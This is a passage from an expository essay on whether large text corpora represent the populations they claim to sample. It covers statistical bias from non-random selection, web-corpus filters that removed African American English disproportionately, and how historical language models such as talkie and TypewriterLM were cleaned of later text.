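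Some claims need both a designed corpus and a representative sample. The literary scholar Ted Underwood has proposed training models with and without a particular group of writers. Comparing them would show what that group contributes to a model, but it would support a claim about the writers' period only if the full corpus represented the period's writing.

The filter that reversed the comparison between forums A and B could also be useful in an experiment. If the social scientist wants to know whether a model learns prejudice mainly from sentences with slurs or from the milder ones around them, she can train one model on the filtered comments and another on the originals, but only if whoever ran the filter kept the text it removed.

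## Whether a very large corpus can stand for a population

Nobody can draw texts at random from everything people write, so researchers often turn to the largest web corpus they can find. An anonymous reviewer of Rogers's paper argued that training sets had become so large that they were no longer samples but "the entire data universe". If so, researchers would not need to ask whether they were representative.

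This argument is older than large language models. *Is your face red?* (2016) describes a 2005 talk in which the computer scientist Ken Church claimed that huge datasets and cheap computing would make representative samples unnecessary. The day before, the post's author had discussed the point with David Lee, who had written a dissertation on sampling problems in the British National Corpus. Lee held that a sample that includes most of the data is still biased if the missing data are not random.

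Rogers replied that the data universe would have to be the totality of human speech and writing. Nobody has collected that, and she hopes nobody ever will, because recording all speech would raise ethical, legal and practical problems. Anything less is a sample, and a skewed one, because people have unequal access to technology and unequal means of defending their privacy and copyright, and platforms such as Facebook keep huge amounts of conversation inaccessible to outsiders. She concluded that anyone who uses an uncontrolled web sample should argue either that these biases are safe to ignore or that the benefits outweigh the risks.

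Her reply doesn't settle how much the missing text matters. A corpus with half of everything ever written would still be a sample, but it might seem too large to misrepresent the whole by much.

### What half of a population is worth

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how far wrong it could go. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, considers a population of any size, of which a share f ends up in the sample. Let G be the feature of interest, for example 1 for a hostile comment and 0 for any other, and let R be 1 for items in the sample and 0 for the rest. The sample average of G then differs from the population average by exactly

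error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between R and G across the whole population, and σ is the standard deviation of G.

The proof starts with the sample average, which is the population average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. The covariance is the correlation of R and G times their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), which gives the formula. The proof doesn't assume random selection, so the formula holds for a web crawl as well as for a survey.

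To judge how much a sample is worth, Meng asks how large a simple random sample would have the same average squared error. For a large population, the answer is approximately

f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ².

If f is one half and ρ is 0.05, this is 1 × 1/0.0025, or 400. The formula does not include the population size, so half of a trillion texts would be no more informative than half of a million.

In the forum where a tenth of the comments are hostile, a correlation of only 0.05 could arise if the corpus included 42.5 per cent of the hostile comments and 50.8 per cent of the others. Hostile comments would then make up 8.5 per cent of the corpus instead of 10 per cent. A random sample of 400 comments would typically be off by the same 1.5 points.

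The researcher with 400 comments would at least know that her estimate was rough. If the forum had a million comments, the corpus would contain 500,000 of them, and the usual formula would give a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.4 to 8.6 per cent. A larger forum would give an even narrower interval around the same wrong figure. Meng calls this growing confidence in a wrong figure the big data paradox.

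Random sampling avoids the problem because it makes ρ shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the population's size. For the 140 million people who voted in the 2016 American election, 1/√N is about 0.00008. A correlation that small is very unlikely when people decide for themselves whether to answer a survey. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large survey that year and saying one would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, 2.3 million answers gave an estimate about as accurate as 400 answers from a random sample would. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the same identity to the 2024 election.

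Accuracy improves slowly at first as coverage grows. With ρ still at 0.05, a corpus with 90 per cent of the population is as accurate as a random sample of 3,600 texts, and one with 99 per cent is as accurate as a random sample of 39,600. At 100 per cent the error is zero. The reviewer's argument therefore works for a small, closed population, such as all the comments on one forum, if someone has archived nearly all of them. It fails for English or for the web, where f is unknown but certainly not close to one.

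### Levels and trends

In 2021 Bradley and colleagues used Meng's measure to criticise two very large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), argued that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose. The measure leaves out errors other than sampling bias, and doesn't show whether a survey can track trends. The objection is fair and applies to corpora too. If a corpus understates hostility by 1.5 points every year, it still correctly shows whether hostility is rising.

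But the error has to stay constant, and it did not in Google Books, a collection of millions of scanned books that many scholars use to trace words over time. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, found that scientific texts made up a growing part of the collection during the twentieth century, so phrases typical of academic articles became more frequent whether or not people had changed how they wrote. Of the English collections they compared, only the second version of the fiction collection was not heavily affected.

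Suppose scientific texts use a word 50 times per million words and all other texts use it 5 times, and neither rate changes. If the scientific share of the corpus grows from 10 to 30 per cent, the overall rate rises from 9.5 to 18.5 per million. A historian could easily mistake this rise for a change in the culture. The collection also has roughly one copy of each book, so a bestseller counts no more than a book hardly anyone read.

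### Pages that Reddit users linked to

Rogers's own example of a representative sample was WebText, GPT-2's training corpus. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI took the links from all Reddit submissions up to December 2017 with a score of at least 3, kept one copy of each page, and removed Wikipedia and pages in languages other than English.

The corpus is good evidence only about the English pages outside Wikipedia that someone on Reddit linked to and other users voted for. It is not good evidence of how Reddit's users write, because they mostly did not write these pages. It is also an incomplete record of what they read and recommended, because it leaves out unpopular links and all links to Wikipedia, and it counts a page once whether users shared it once or a thousand times.

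In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined a public replica of WebText, a corpus of web pages linked from Reddit. One per cent of the replica's 311,000 websites supplied 75 per cent of the documents, and the most common sources were British and American news outlets. Reddit's users in 2016 were 71 per cent male, and 59 per cent were between 18 and 29. Professional journalists therefore wrote much of the text, and users who were mostly male and mostly young selected it.

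### Whose pages the filters removed

Bender and colleagues criticised the word list used to filter C4, a corpus that Google made from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without that list. They used a classifier to sort the documents by variety of English and measured how many of each variety the list removed.

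| Variety, according to the classifier | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Dodge and colleagues also sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Some of the removed pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were about same-sex marriage.

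Quality filters also favour some writers over others. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. It gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The scores did not match ratings of factual accuracy or literary prizes. The schools were not a random sample, since they all used the same website template, but the results show that the filter ranks texts by topic and style even within one kind of publication.

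Newer corpora have the same problem. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public corpora for African American English and found it underrepresented in all of them relative to the American population. It made up 0.18 per cent of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, 0.03 per cent in FineWeb and 0.01 per cent in DCLM-Baseline. Of the 16 automatic filters they tested, 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English.

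Both studies depend on the same classifier, which was trained on tweets and performs badly on web pages. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English to read texts that it had picked out of C4. The readers found features of the variety in only 45 per cent of the texts that the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and in 23 per cent of those above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The figure of 42 per cent therefore partly measures how often the word list removed such pages, and the true share of African American English in these corpora is probably lower than the estimates.

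Most of the shortage of African American English in C4 already existed in the crawl or arose in cleaning before the word list was applied. The classifier assigned 0.11 per cent of the documents to African American English without the word list and 0.07 per cent with it. Deas and colleagues suspect that sources matter more than filters, because most of the filters they tested would keep natural conversation, but it is rarely available online.

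The word list also had a subtler effect on the African American English that remained. Omitting "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature of the variety in the unfiltered texts but was much rarer in the filtered ones. A linguist who used C4 would therefore misjudge how speakers of the variety write, as well as how many there are.

### Where the words come from

Half of C4's pages come from servers in the United States. For every 1,000 of these pages, Dodge and colleagues found 34 from India and fewer than one each from Pakistan and Nigeria, although each of those three countries has tens of millions of English speakers. Server location does not reliably show where writers live, because many websites rent servers abroad.

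Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, located web pages by their national domain, such as .ca for Canada, and tweets by the city they came from. They compared the number of words from each region with its population.

| Region | Share of people | Share of web words | Share of Twitter words |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 23.3% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
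| East Asia | 22.3% | 13.2% | 2.3% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 10.1% | 2.6% | 6.1% |
| Western Europe | 5.7% | 14.6% | 19.9% |
| Eastern Europe | 2.4% | 27.4% | 7.8% |

Across countries, the number of words in each corpus correlated with population at 0.39. The best adjustments raised this to 0.49 for the web (adjusting for internet access) and 0.60 for Twitter (adjusting for income per person). The two corpora correlated with each other at only 0.05.

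Dunn and Adams took that last figure as a strong sign that the web and Twitter represent different populations, and thought their methods were unlikely to explain it. Dunn's later *Mapping Languages* (2020) makes this doubtful. A new version of the web corpus had a correlation of 0.55 with Twitter, compared with 0.02 for the old version. Much of the disagreement must therefore have come from how the researchers collected and processed the pages. For example, leaving out .com addresses removes most American websites but few Estonian ones.

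A researcher can correct for the uneven representation of countries because their populations are known. To match the world's population, she would have to weight each word from South Asia in the web corpus about 100 times as heavily as each word from Eastern Europe. But this does not correct for who writes online within a country.

*Representations of Language Varieties Are Reliable Given Corpus Similarity Measures* (Dunn, 2021) provides the best evidence in favour of such corpora. Dunn compared web pages with tweets for 84 national varieties of nine languages, using the frequencies of three-character sequences in samples of a million words. If either source represented the local language badly, the similarity between the two should vary widely from country to country, but it did not. On a scale where 1 means the sequences are ranked identically, the averages for English ran from 0.43 in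 Hong Kong to 0.51 in Nigeria, and those for Spanish from 0.48 to 0.55.

Dunn then ranked the varieties of each language by how far they were from its average. The rankings from the web and from Twitter correlated at 0.45 across all languages, but at only 0.05 for Spanish. He warns that agreement between two sources does not make them valid, and both could easily miss the same people, such as those who rarely go online. But he cites dialect surveys that broadly match tweets and web pages. A web corpus may therefore be good enough to compare New Zealand English with Australian English, even though it badly misrepresents how much of the world's English comes from each country.

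### Text that no person wrote

Meng's formula needs one assumption, that everything in the sample belongs to the target population (Meng, 2022, *Building Representative Miniatures out of Non-representative Big Data*). If the population is what people write, machine-written pages in the corpus violate this assumption.

C4 already contained machine-generated text. Its largest single source was Google's patent site, and Dodge and colleagues found that more than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English. Most of those were probably machine translations, though some offices also accept translations from the applicant. By 2021, according to Rogers, GPT-3 was generating 4.5 billion words a day. At that rate, it would take about five weeks to produce as much text as C4 contains, although much of its output never reached the public web.

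Later estimates are far higher. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl and estimated that by late 2024 machines were writing about half of new articles. The same year Ahrefs, which sells tools for search marketing, found some machine-written text on 74 per cent of 900,000 new pages, but judged only 2.5 per cent to be entirely machine-written. Ahrefs's 74 per cent is higher than Graphite's estimate partly because it includes pages with any machine-written text, while Graphite counted only articles that were mostly machine-written. Both firms relied on detectors that make mistakes, so neither estimate is precise enough to use as a correction.

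Machine-written pages can have a large effect on a measurement. If a phrase occurs on 1 per cent of the pages people write and 5 per cent of the pages machines write, it will occur on 3 per cent of the pages in a corpus with equal numbers of each. Collecting more pages in the same proportions would not bring the figure closer to 1 per cent. For studies of how people write, an older crawl may now be better than a larger recent one.

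### If every corpus is selected

Rogers concludes that people who build corpora cannot avoid curation and can only decide how much thought to give it. WebText is an example. OpenAI writes in the *gpt 2* repository that it used only pages "curated/filtered by humans", meaning Reddit voters, so a developer who uses WebText unchanged accepts those voters' taste. Switching to raw Common Crawl would not give the developer a neutral corpus either, because its contents depend on which pages the crawler chose and on how unevenly websites are spread between countries. Ignoring how the pages in either corpus were selected does not make the selection fairer.

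She adds that no corpus contains "language in general". A sample of Londoners, for instance, cannot stand for British English. The choice of corpus also has consequences outside research, because people learn from the language around them. A widely used system adds its own text to what they read and works better for people who write in ways it can process. Its developers therefore influence how people write, whether they mean to or not.

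This is a good reply to anyone who calls an unfiltered crawl neutral. It does not show that further filtering is harmless, and Rogers does not claim that it does. A social scientist who chooses to study only Reddit has defined her population. If someone then deletes the abusive comments, her sample represents that population less well.

A filter can make a corpus more or less representative of a broader population. C4's word list reduced the amount of African American English, which was already too scarce. Removing some of the Eastern European pages from Dunn and Adams's web corpus would bring it closer to the world's population. A researcher needs information from outside the corpus to know which effect a filter will have. Meng points out that nobody can estimate ρ from the sample alone, because every item in it has the same value of R. The information could come from a census, the texts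 that a filter removed, or a small random sample if a list of the population exists.

### What documentation can repair

Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting where a web corpus's text came from, what it contains, and what the filters excluded. Documentation of the exclusions is the rarest of the three and the most useful for correcting a filter. Dodge and colleagues released C4 in three versions, with different amounts of filtering, so that other researchers could study the removed pages. Deas and colleagues used two of these versions to show how the word list had changed the grammar of the remaining text.

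Some of this work has to happen while people build the corpus. Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, recommends that builders of dialect corpora keep the original spelling beside any standardised version, record each change, and label machine-written text and store it separately. He warns that without a record of where its texts came from, a dialect corpus becomes "a proxy for platform use".

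With good records, a researcher can narrow her claim to the population the corpus covers, or weight the texts. If the removal rates for C4 were accurate, she could count each surviving document in African American English 1.72 times and each white-aligned one 1.07 times. This would restore the balance that existed before the word list was applied, but it would not recover the pages with banned words.

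Documentation also can't supply facts that nobody recorded. Dodge and colleagues note that web pages often lack the information about authors that is recommended for smaller datasets. Even when the facts are available, they may only show that the corpus cannot support a claim. The book chapter *Datasets* describes TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech from the 1980s whose makers noted the sex, race and dialect region of its 630 speakers. Of these, 578 were white and two were American Indian, both men, who each read ten sentences. Giving those 20 sentences more weight would not make up for the lack of recordings of American Indian women.

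## Which cleaning leaves a sample intact, as shown by models trained on old text

Makers of web corpora rarely say which population they want to sample, but makers of historical language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, at least specify a period. They want to preserve that period's outlook, including its prejudices, but still delete a great deal of text before training.

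Cleaning can do four things to a corpus:

1. remove items from outside the target population, such as a modern preface to an old book;
2. repair errors that arose when someone recorded the text;
3. remove duplicates;
4. remove genuine members of the population because someone finds them unwelcome.

Removing texts from outside the population and repairing errors bring the sample closer to the population. Removing duplicates is harmless for some claims but not for others. Removing texts that belong to the population but are unwanted makes the sample less representative, unless the researcher knows the weights that would correct for their removal. These operations are hard to separate in practice because a rule designed for one often performs another.

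### Why prompting a modern model is not enough

A modern model has been trained on text about everything that happened after the period it is asked to imitate. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare it to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed. If a modern model could ignore later events when asked to write like someone from 1910, nobody would need to train a model on old text, which costs much more.

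In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could imitate the prose of a past period. They gave it passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. A second model, trained to estimate when a text was written, then dated the continuations. The researchers compared these dates with those it gave the real books, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence was 0.310 when GPT-4o's prompt contained one example and 0.350 when it contained 20. It was 0.006 for GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914.

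They also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a smaller modern model, on about 2,000 passages from the period. Its divergence was 0.002, lower than GPT-1914's. But the dating model probably relied on coarse features of style, so the researchers turned to human readers. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as beriberi and sunrise on the moon. Many doctors then blamed beriberi on a fungus, and a writer in 1913 imagined the lunar sunrise as richly coloured. For each question, experts saw one answer from the period and three from modern models, and picked the one they thought was genuine.

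| Source of the answer | How often experts picked it |
|---|---|
| Books of 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on the period | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% |

The experts could still tell the fine-tuned model's writing from real prose, though it fooled them fairly often. GPT-1914 was not included in this test, and its writing is less coherent than GPT-4o's. The case for training on old text alone therefore rests on the dating test and on the argument that a model cannot repeat later ideas if its corpus contains none. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (Fittschen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds some support with its finding that models trained from scratch on period text kept historical periods apart better than fine-tuned modern models did.

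### What the models learn from

Göttlich and his co-authors built Ranke-4B, a family of language models. The developer news site daily.dev lists five versions, whose training text ends in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, so a researcher could compare outlooks from before and after a war or a depression. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model trained on English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose a cutoff of the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works published up to then.

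TypewriterLM has the best-documented sources of the three. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained it on text from 1700 to 1913 and describe it in *A Language Model from 1913*. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7 per cent of its corpus, books from the British Library 1.7 per cent, and parliamentary debates 0.4 per cent. The rest is scientific papers, reports of London criminal trials, and small collections of literature, dialogue and pamphlets.

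Three other projects describe their cleaning in useful detail. *TIMECAPSULE* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) used mostly British texts from 1800 to 1875, and *Wieszcz-XIX* covers Polish from 1800 to 1918. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) was an attempt to build a Classical Chinese model with a cutoff before the First Opium War.

| Model | Period of its text | Parameters | Size of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
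| talkie | to 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | to 1913, or one of four later dates | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| TimeCapsule | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 16 billion words |
| Lüshi-1840 | to 1840 | 1 billion | 1.2 billion tokens |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 1800–1918 | up to 0.35 billion | 6.7 billion tokens |

### Text from outside the period

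Temporal leakage happens when later text or knowledge gets into a model meant to stop at a given date. A scanned book from 1850 may contain a modern introduction, a library's stamp or a scanning company's notice, and a catalogue may misdate the whole book. None of this belongs to the population being sampled, so removing it doesn't harm the sample.

Luo and colleagues removed ownership stamps, donors' notes, catalogue numbers and web addresses. They also removed title-page lines that give a book's price or its publisher's address. The original printers put those lines there. Someone studying the period's prose doesn't need them, but a historian of the book trade would want them.

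No project has kept all later text out. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to find documents with anachronistic phrases and removed those documents from talkie's training corpus. The model still named Franklin D. Roosevelt when asked who was president of the United States in 1936, and it listed laws from his New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version also produced some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

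TypewriterLM generated text saying that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an early version generated a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to likely sources that were misdated because library catalogues often date a periodical by the year it began. A volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* that mentions the new republic was dated 1882, and a volume of the House of Representatives' journal that mentions the Act was dated 1789.

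Chinese collections caused worse trouble because they often give no dates. Liu initially assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, matched the Liang dynasty of the sixth century, so his collected works were included. The rule also missed most of the books that belonged in the corpus. Text from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644, made up only about 1.5 per cent of a corpus that should have run to 1840. When Liu gave the resulting model the Qing reign names up to the one current in 1840, it continued with the next, which began after 1840.

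#### Genuine text that looks modern

A stricter filter catches more later text but also deletes more genuine text. *Wieszcz-XIX* found the word *telefon*, which looks modern, in 72,719 of the 298,102 documents collected, about a quarter. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the Polish press of 1914. A 1908 newspaper mentioned 1968 because a loan would run until then, and a scanning error turned 1289 into 1989 in an encyclopedia. Expert readers make similar mistakes. One of two literature scholars who tested TimeCapsule's output judged a genuine Dickens passage to be machine-written because it contained "brick-and-mortar", which he took for a phrase of the 1990s.

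To reduce false alarms, *Wieszcz-XIX* excluded a document for an ambiguous sign, such as a web address, only if its spelling also looked modern. Spelling counted as modern if at least half of certain words ended in *-cja*, which later became standard, instead of the older *-cya*. But some newspapers of the period already preferred *-cja*. In Lwów, *Dziennik Polski* used it 98 per cent of the time and *Gazeta Lwowska* 5 per cent. If a digital library had stamped its web address on an issue of each, the rule would exclude the issue of *Dziennik Polski* and keep the issue of *Gazeta Lwowska*.

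Such mistakes would affect some regions more than others, since *-cja* accounts for 52 per cent of these forms in print from the Russian Empire, compared with 24 per cent in print from Austria-Hungary and 7 per cent in print from the German Empire. The damage is probably small, because this rule caught only 1,532 documents, and some of those really were modern. The mistakes would matter more to someone studying the history of the spelling.

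#### Checking the filter

In the Polish collection, 331 documents contained the word "hitler" before cleaning and none did afterwards. Liu points out that this kind of check only confirms that the rules ran. A better check is to search for signs of later text that the filter did not use. Liu had a modern language model sort books by date and deleted paragraphs with late reign names, but the list of names began in 1851. A search of the cleaned corpus for other signs found 14 dates from the 1840s, at least four whole books from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

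Besides its own word list, *Wieszcz-XIX* used library records, which showed that 90 of the remaining documents were certainly later text. Most were modern translations of older works, and 11 were volumes of Proust in a Polish translation of the late 1930s. The 90 documents made up 0.04 per cent of the corpus.

Whether so little modern text matters depends on the claim. Suppose 0.1 per cent of a corpus is modern, and a word occurs 10 times per million tokens in the old text and 100 times in the modern text. Its overall rate is 10.09 per million, an error of less than 1 per cent. But if the word did not exist in the period, the same leak puts 5,400 occurrences of it into a corpus the size of TypewriterLM's, plenty for a model to learn from. A historian can therefore count common words despite some leakage, but a researcher asking whether people could have foreseen a war needs a corpus with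 almost none.

Questioning the model is another useful test. Luo and colleagues asked their model about 576 events from before its cutoff and 1,168 from after it. Their more thoroughly tuned version gave the right year and some correct detail for 6.2 per cent of the earlier events and for only one of the later ones (0.1 per cent). If its corpus had covered later events as thoroughly as earlier ones, it should have got about 72 of the later ones right. The leak is therefore small, but a model that recalls so little of what it was supposed to learn could easily have absorbed later facts that the test missed. Liu had found later material by searching the corpus, but none of Liu's tests of the model revealed it.

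### Errors in the recording

All the text in talkie's corpus was originally on paper. Optical character recognition (OCR) software, which converts page images to text, garbles letters and mixes up columns. These errors come from the scanning process, so correcting them restores what the population wrote.

Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts and compared them on 63 tests. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary OCR output reached 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Cleaning the output with simple rules raised this to about 70 per cent. The tests measured ability, not faithfulness to the period, but a model trained on garbled words will also learn less about how people wrote.

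Newer transcription software uses models trained on modern text and images. It makes fewer errors, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserted modern facts into the old texts. An inserted fact is worse for a historical model than a garbled word, which a reader can usually recognise as a mistake. The team is developing its own OCR system for historical text to transcribe the corpus again.

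To measure the errors in the Polish corpus, its compiler tried to correct 20 short passages by hand. Nine could not be corrected, mostly because the software had interleaved two columns or inserted part of a neighbouring article. In the other 11, only 0.68 per cent of the characters were wrong. An average error rate for those 11 alone would not count the damage to the other nine.

#### Discarding what is hard to read

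Discarding badly scanned texts instead of repairing them can skew a sample. Cheap paper, worn type and crowded columns are all hard to scan, and texts printed that way can easily differ in content from the rest. Luo and colleagues kept only the Harvard books that scored above 92 for OCR quality, but the books they discarded were as much a part of the period as the ones they kept.

Suppose a corpus contains equal amounts of text from books and newspapers, and a slang word occurs twice per million words in the books and 10 times in the newspapers. Its overall rate is 6 per million. If a quality filter keeps 90 per cent of the book text and 40 per cent of the newspaper text, the rate falls to about 4.5, even though the filter doesn't target slang. *Wieszcz-XIX* took the safer approach of publishing an error score for every document and letting users choose the threshold. A threshold of 5 per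 cent suspicious words would remove 2.1 per cent of the scanned text, and a threshold of 3 per cent would remove 13.3 per cent.

#### Old spelling is not an error

Modernising a text also differs from repairing it. Grigorian and Yaghoobian kept old forms such as "connexion", and trained their own tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) to split such words less often than a modern one does. *Wieszcz-XIX* likewise kept the spelling of its scans. Under 1 per cent of its text came from a library of carefully transcribed literature that had already modernised the spelling. These transcriptions have almost no scanning errors, but they are not evidence of how people spelled at the time.

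The Chinese corpus has a similar defect throughout, because twentieth-century editors added its punctuation and paragraph breaks. Liu therefore claims only that the wording predates the cutoff. A researcher could use that corpus to study old vocabulary but not old punctuation.

### Copies, reprints and editions

Two scans of the same newspaper issue record one publication, so keeping both would count it twice. Many of the duplicates in the Polish corpus were like this, including issues catalogued under several numbers and scans that Google had uploaded three times. The compiler removed 418 documents, or 0.2 per cent of the text.

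A reprint is different because a publisher decided that people would buy the work again. Suppose a library holds 100 volumes, of which 70 are works in one edition each and 30 are editions of a single hymn book. An idiom found only in the hymn book occurs in 30 per cent of the volumes but in one of 71 works, or 1.4 per cent. For a claim about what authors wrote, 1.4 per cent is the better figure, while 30 per cent is closer to what publishers offered readers, though it ignores how many copies of each edition they printed.

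Software that removes similar documents does so regardless of why they are similar. *Wieszcz-XIX* grouped documents by shared five-word sequences, aiming to catch pairs with at least 80 per cent of these in common, and kept the longest document in each group. This could delete a lightly revised second edition as well as a repeated scan. It also misses a short text inside a longer one, and two editions of the same work with different spellings. Liu removed 1,388 books because at least 70 per cent of a sample of each book's clauses occurred in a larger book that stayed in the corpus. This avoids repeating the same words, but it also removes evidence that a work was published both separately and in a collection.

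Developers also remove duplicates to test the model fairly, which is a separate concern from representing the population. They set some documents aside for the test, and it is too easy if the training text contains the same documents. Of 2,944 Polish documents set aside for testing, 180 had at least half of their five-word sequences in the training text. The corpus's compiler moved those 180 into the training text. This made the test fair without deleting anything, so a researcher who needs the reprints can keep them.

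### Genuine text that someone does not want

The makers of these models generally chose to keep offensive views. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the values of its sources and can offend. Luo and colleagues give a similar warning and plan to add safeguards to later releases. Ranke-4B's makers plan to release its training text and to set rules for access to sensitive material.

Grigorian and Yaghoobian defend this choice most fully, calling it "archival honesty". They argue that a Victorian model without racial and imperial assumptions would be useless for studying how those assumptions arose. To illustrate, they mapped how the model represents 50 terms. "Progress" appeared near "dominion", "conquest" and "empire", while in BERT, a modern model, it appeared near "improvement" and "machine".

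The map is weak evidence of historical change because BERT is a different kind of model as well as a newer one, and the mapping method can distort distances. But removing imperialist writing from the corpus would probably weaken the association, much as removing hostile passages would soften the stereotypes that Garg and colleagues found in text from 1910.

The same projects also removed plenty of genuine text for more routine reasons. In the Harvard books, Luo and colleagues discarded paragraphs of fewer than 100 characters to get rid of scanning fragments, but a line of dialogue is often shorter than that. The Polish compiler dropped any line of four or more words if fewer than 55 per cent of the words were made of letters. Where the compiler could check the effect, this rule removed about an eighth of the text and 52 per cent of the digits. Many of the deleted lines came from tables and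 price lists, so the corpus is a poor source on prices.

Small changes to such a rule can have large effects. *Wieszcz-XIX* identified Polish text partly by its share of common words such as "and" and "in", with a minimum of 3 per cent. A 5 per cent minimum would have discarded 373 files, including a large nineteenth-century encyclopedia whose terse entries use few of these words.

These deletions make a sample unrepresentative for the same reason that deleting prejudice does, but only for claims about the features they affect. A missing price list hardly changes what the corpus shows about attitudes to empire, but missing dialogue could matter to someone studying slang. The makers of these models published rules that let a user work out some of the effects. Outsiders had less information about talkie at first. When the model came out in April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison still hoped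 that its makers would release the training text, all of which was out of copyright (Willison 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

### Modern habits from instruction tuning

Even a perfectly cleaned corpus does not keep out modern influence if developers then turn the model into a chatbot. A base model only continues text, so developers use instruction tuning to make it answer questions, training it further on example requests and replies. Nobody wrote such examples for a machine in 1913, and if a modern model writes them, the tuning trains the older-text model to reproduce the modern model's habits.

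Levine and colleagues first took examples from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, to judge talkie's replies, and trained talkie to produce more of the kind it judged better. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. But this training left an earlier version of talkie answering in listicles, the numbered lists common on websites. The team hopes to use its historical models as judges in future.

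TypewriterLM's makers instead restricted the words in its example replies. Each reply y had to draw on a passage p from before the cutoff, and it passed only if

words(y) ⊆ V(p) ∪ A,

where V(p) is the set of words in the passage and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". The checker allowed for changes in word endings and for scanning errors. Numbers also had to come from the passage. Luo and colleagues made one set of about 1,000 examples, and another of nearly 288,000 for which a version of their own model wrote the questions.

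The restriction reduced performance only slightly. On 376 requests that a person of the period could have understood, a modern judge preferred the version trained on the small set to a rival historical model in 46.5 per cent of comparisons. Modern models had freely written the rival's example answers.

The restriction keeps out words like "television", but it cannot keep out modern opinions, because a passage arguing against equal wages for women contains all the words needed to argue for them. Modern models also helped choose which examples to keep, so present-day ideas of a good answer could influence the result. The version trained on the large set gave the correct year, 1919, for the founding of the International Labour Organization, and Luo and colleagues have not found the source of that answer.

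Underwood and colleagues doubt that any method can fully solve this, because no real conversation exists between someone from 1914 and someone from the twenty-first century. A chat with a historical model therefore has no counterpart in the population its corpus represents. The base model is better evidence than the chatbot for claims about how people of the period wrote.

### What survived, and who scanned it

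Removing every later word and every scanning error from a corpus still leaves only what libraries kept and digitised. According to Göttlich and colleagues, the researcher Ahmad argued at their workshop that historical models inherit inequalities in which archives survive, which ones institutions scan, and which languages dominate. Such a model condenses particular archives and can reproduce the colonial hierarchies that shaped them.

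The Jagiellonian library in Kraków supplied 78.6 per cent of the text in the Polish corpus, and 62 per cent of the scanned documents came from Austria-Hungary, one of three empires that ruled Polish speakers. The corpus has nothing from Poland's National Library, which has a better collection of the period's press, because its server blocked access when the compiler was collecting text in the summer of 2026. The *-cja* spelling accounts for 28 per cent of the relevant forms in the corpus as a whole, but that figure depends heavily on which empire's newspapers the Kraków library happened to hold.

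Grigorian and Yaghoobian acknowledge that their model mostly reflects elite authors in Britain and under-represents working-class, colonised and oral traditions. This weakens their claim that the corpus's ratio of masculine to feminine pronouns, 4.99 to 1, is historically accurate. They are right not to alter the ratio, but 37 per cent of the documents are parliamentary or legal. A collection with more novels and fewer statutes would probably have a lower ratio, and nobody has shown which mixture matches Victorian print.

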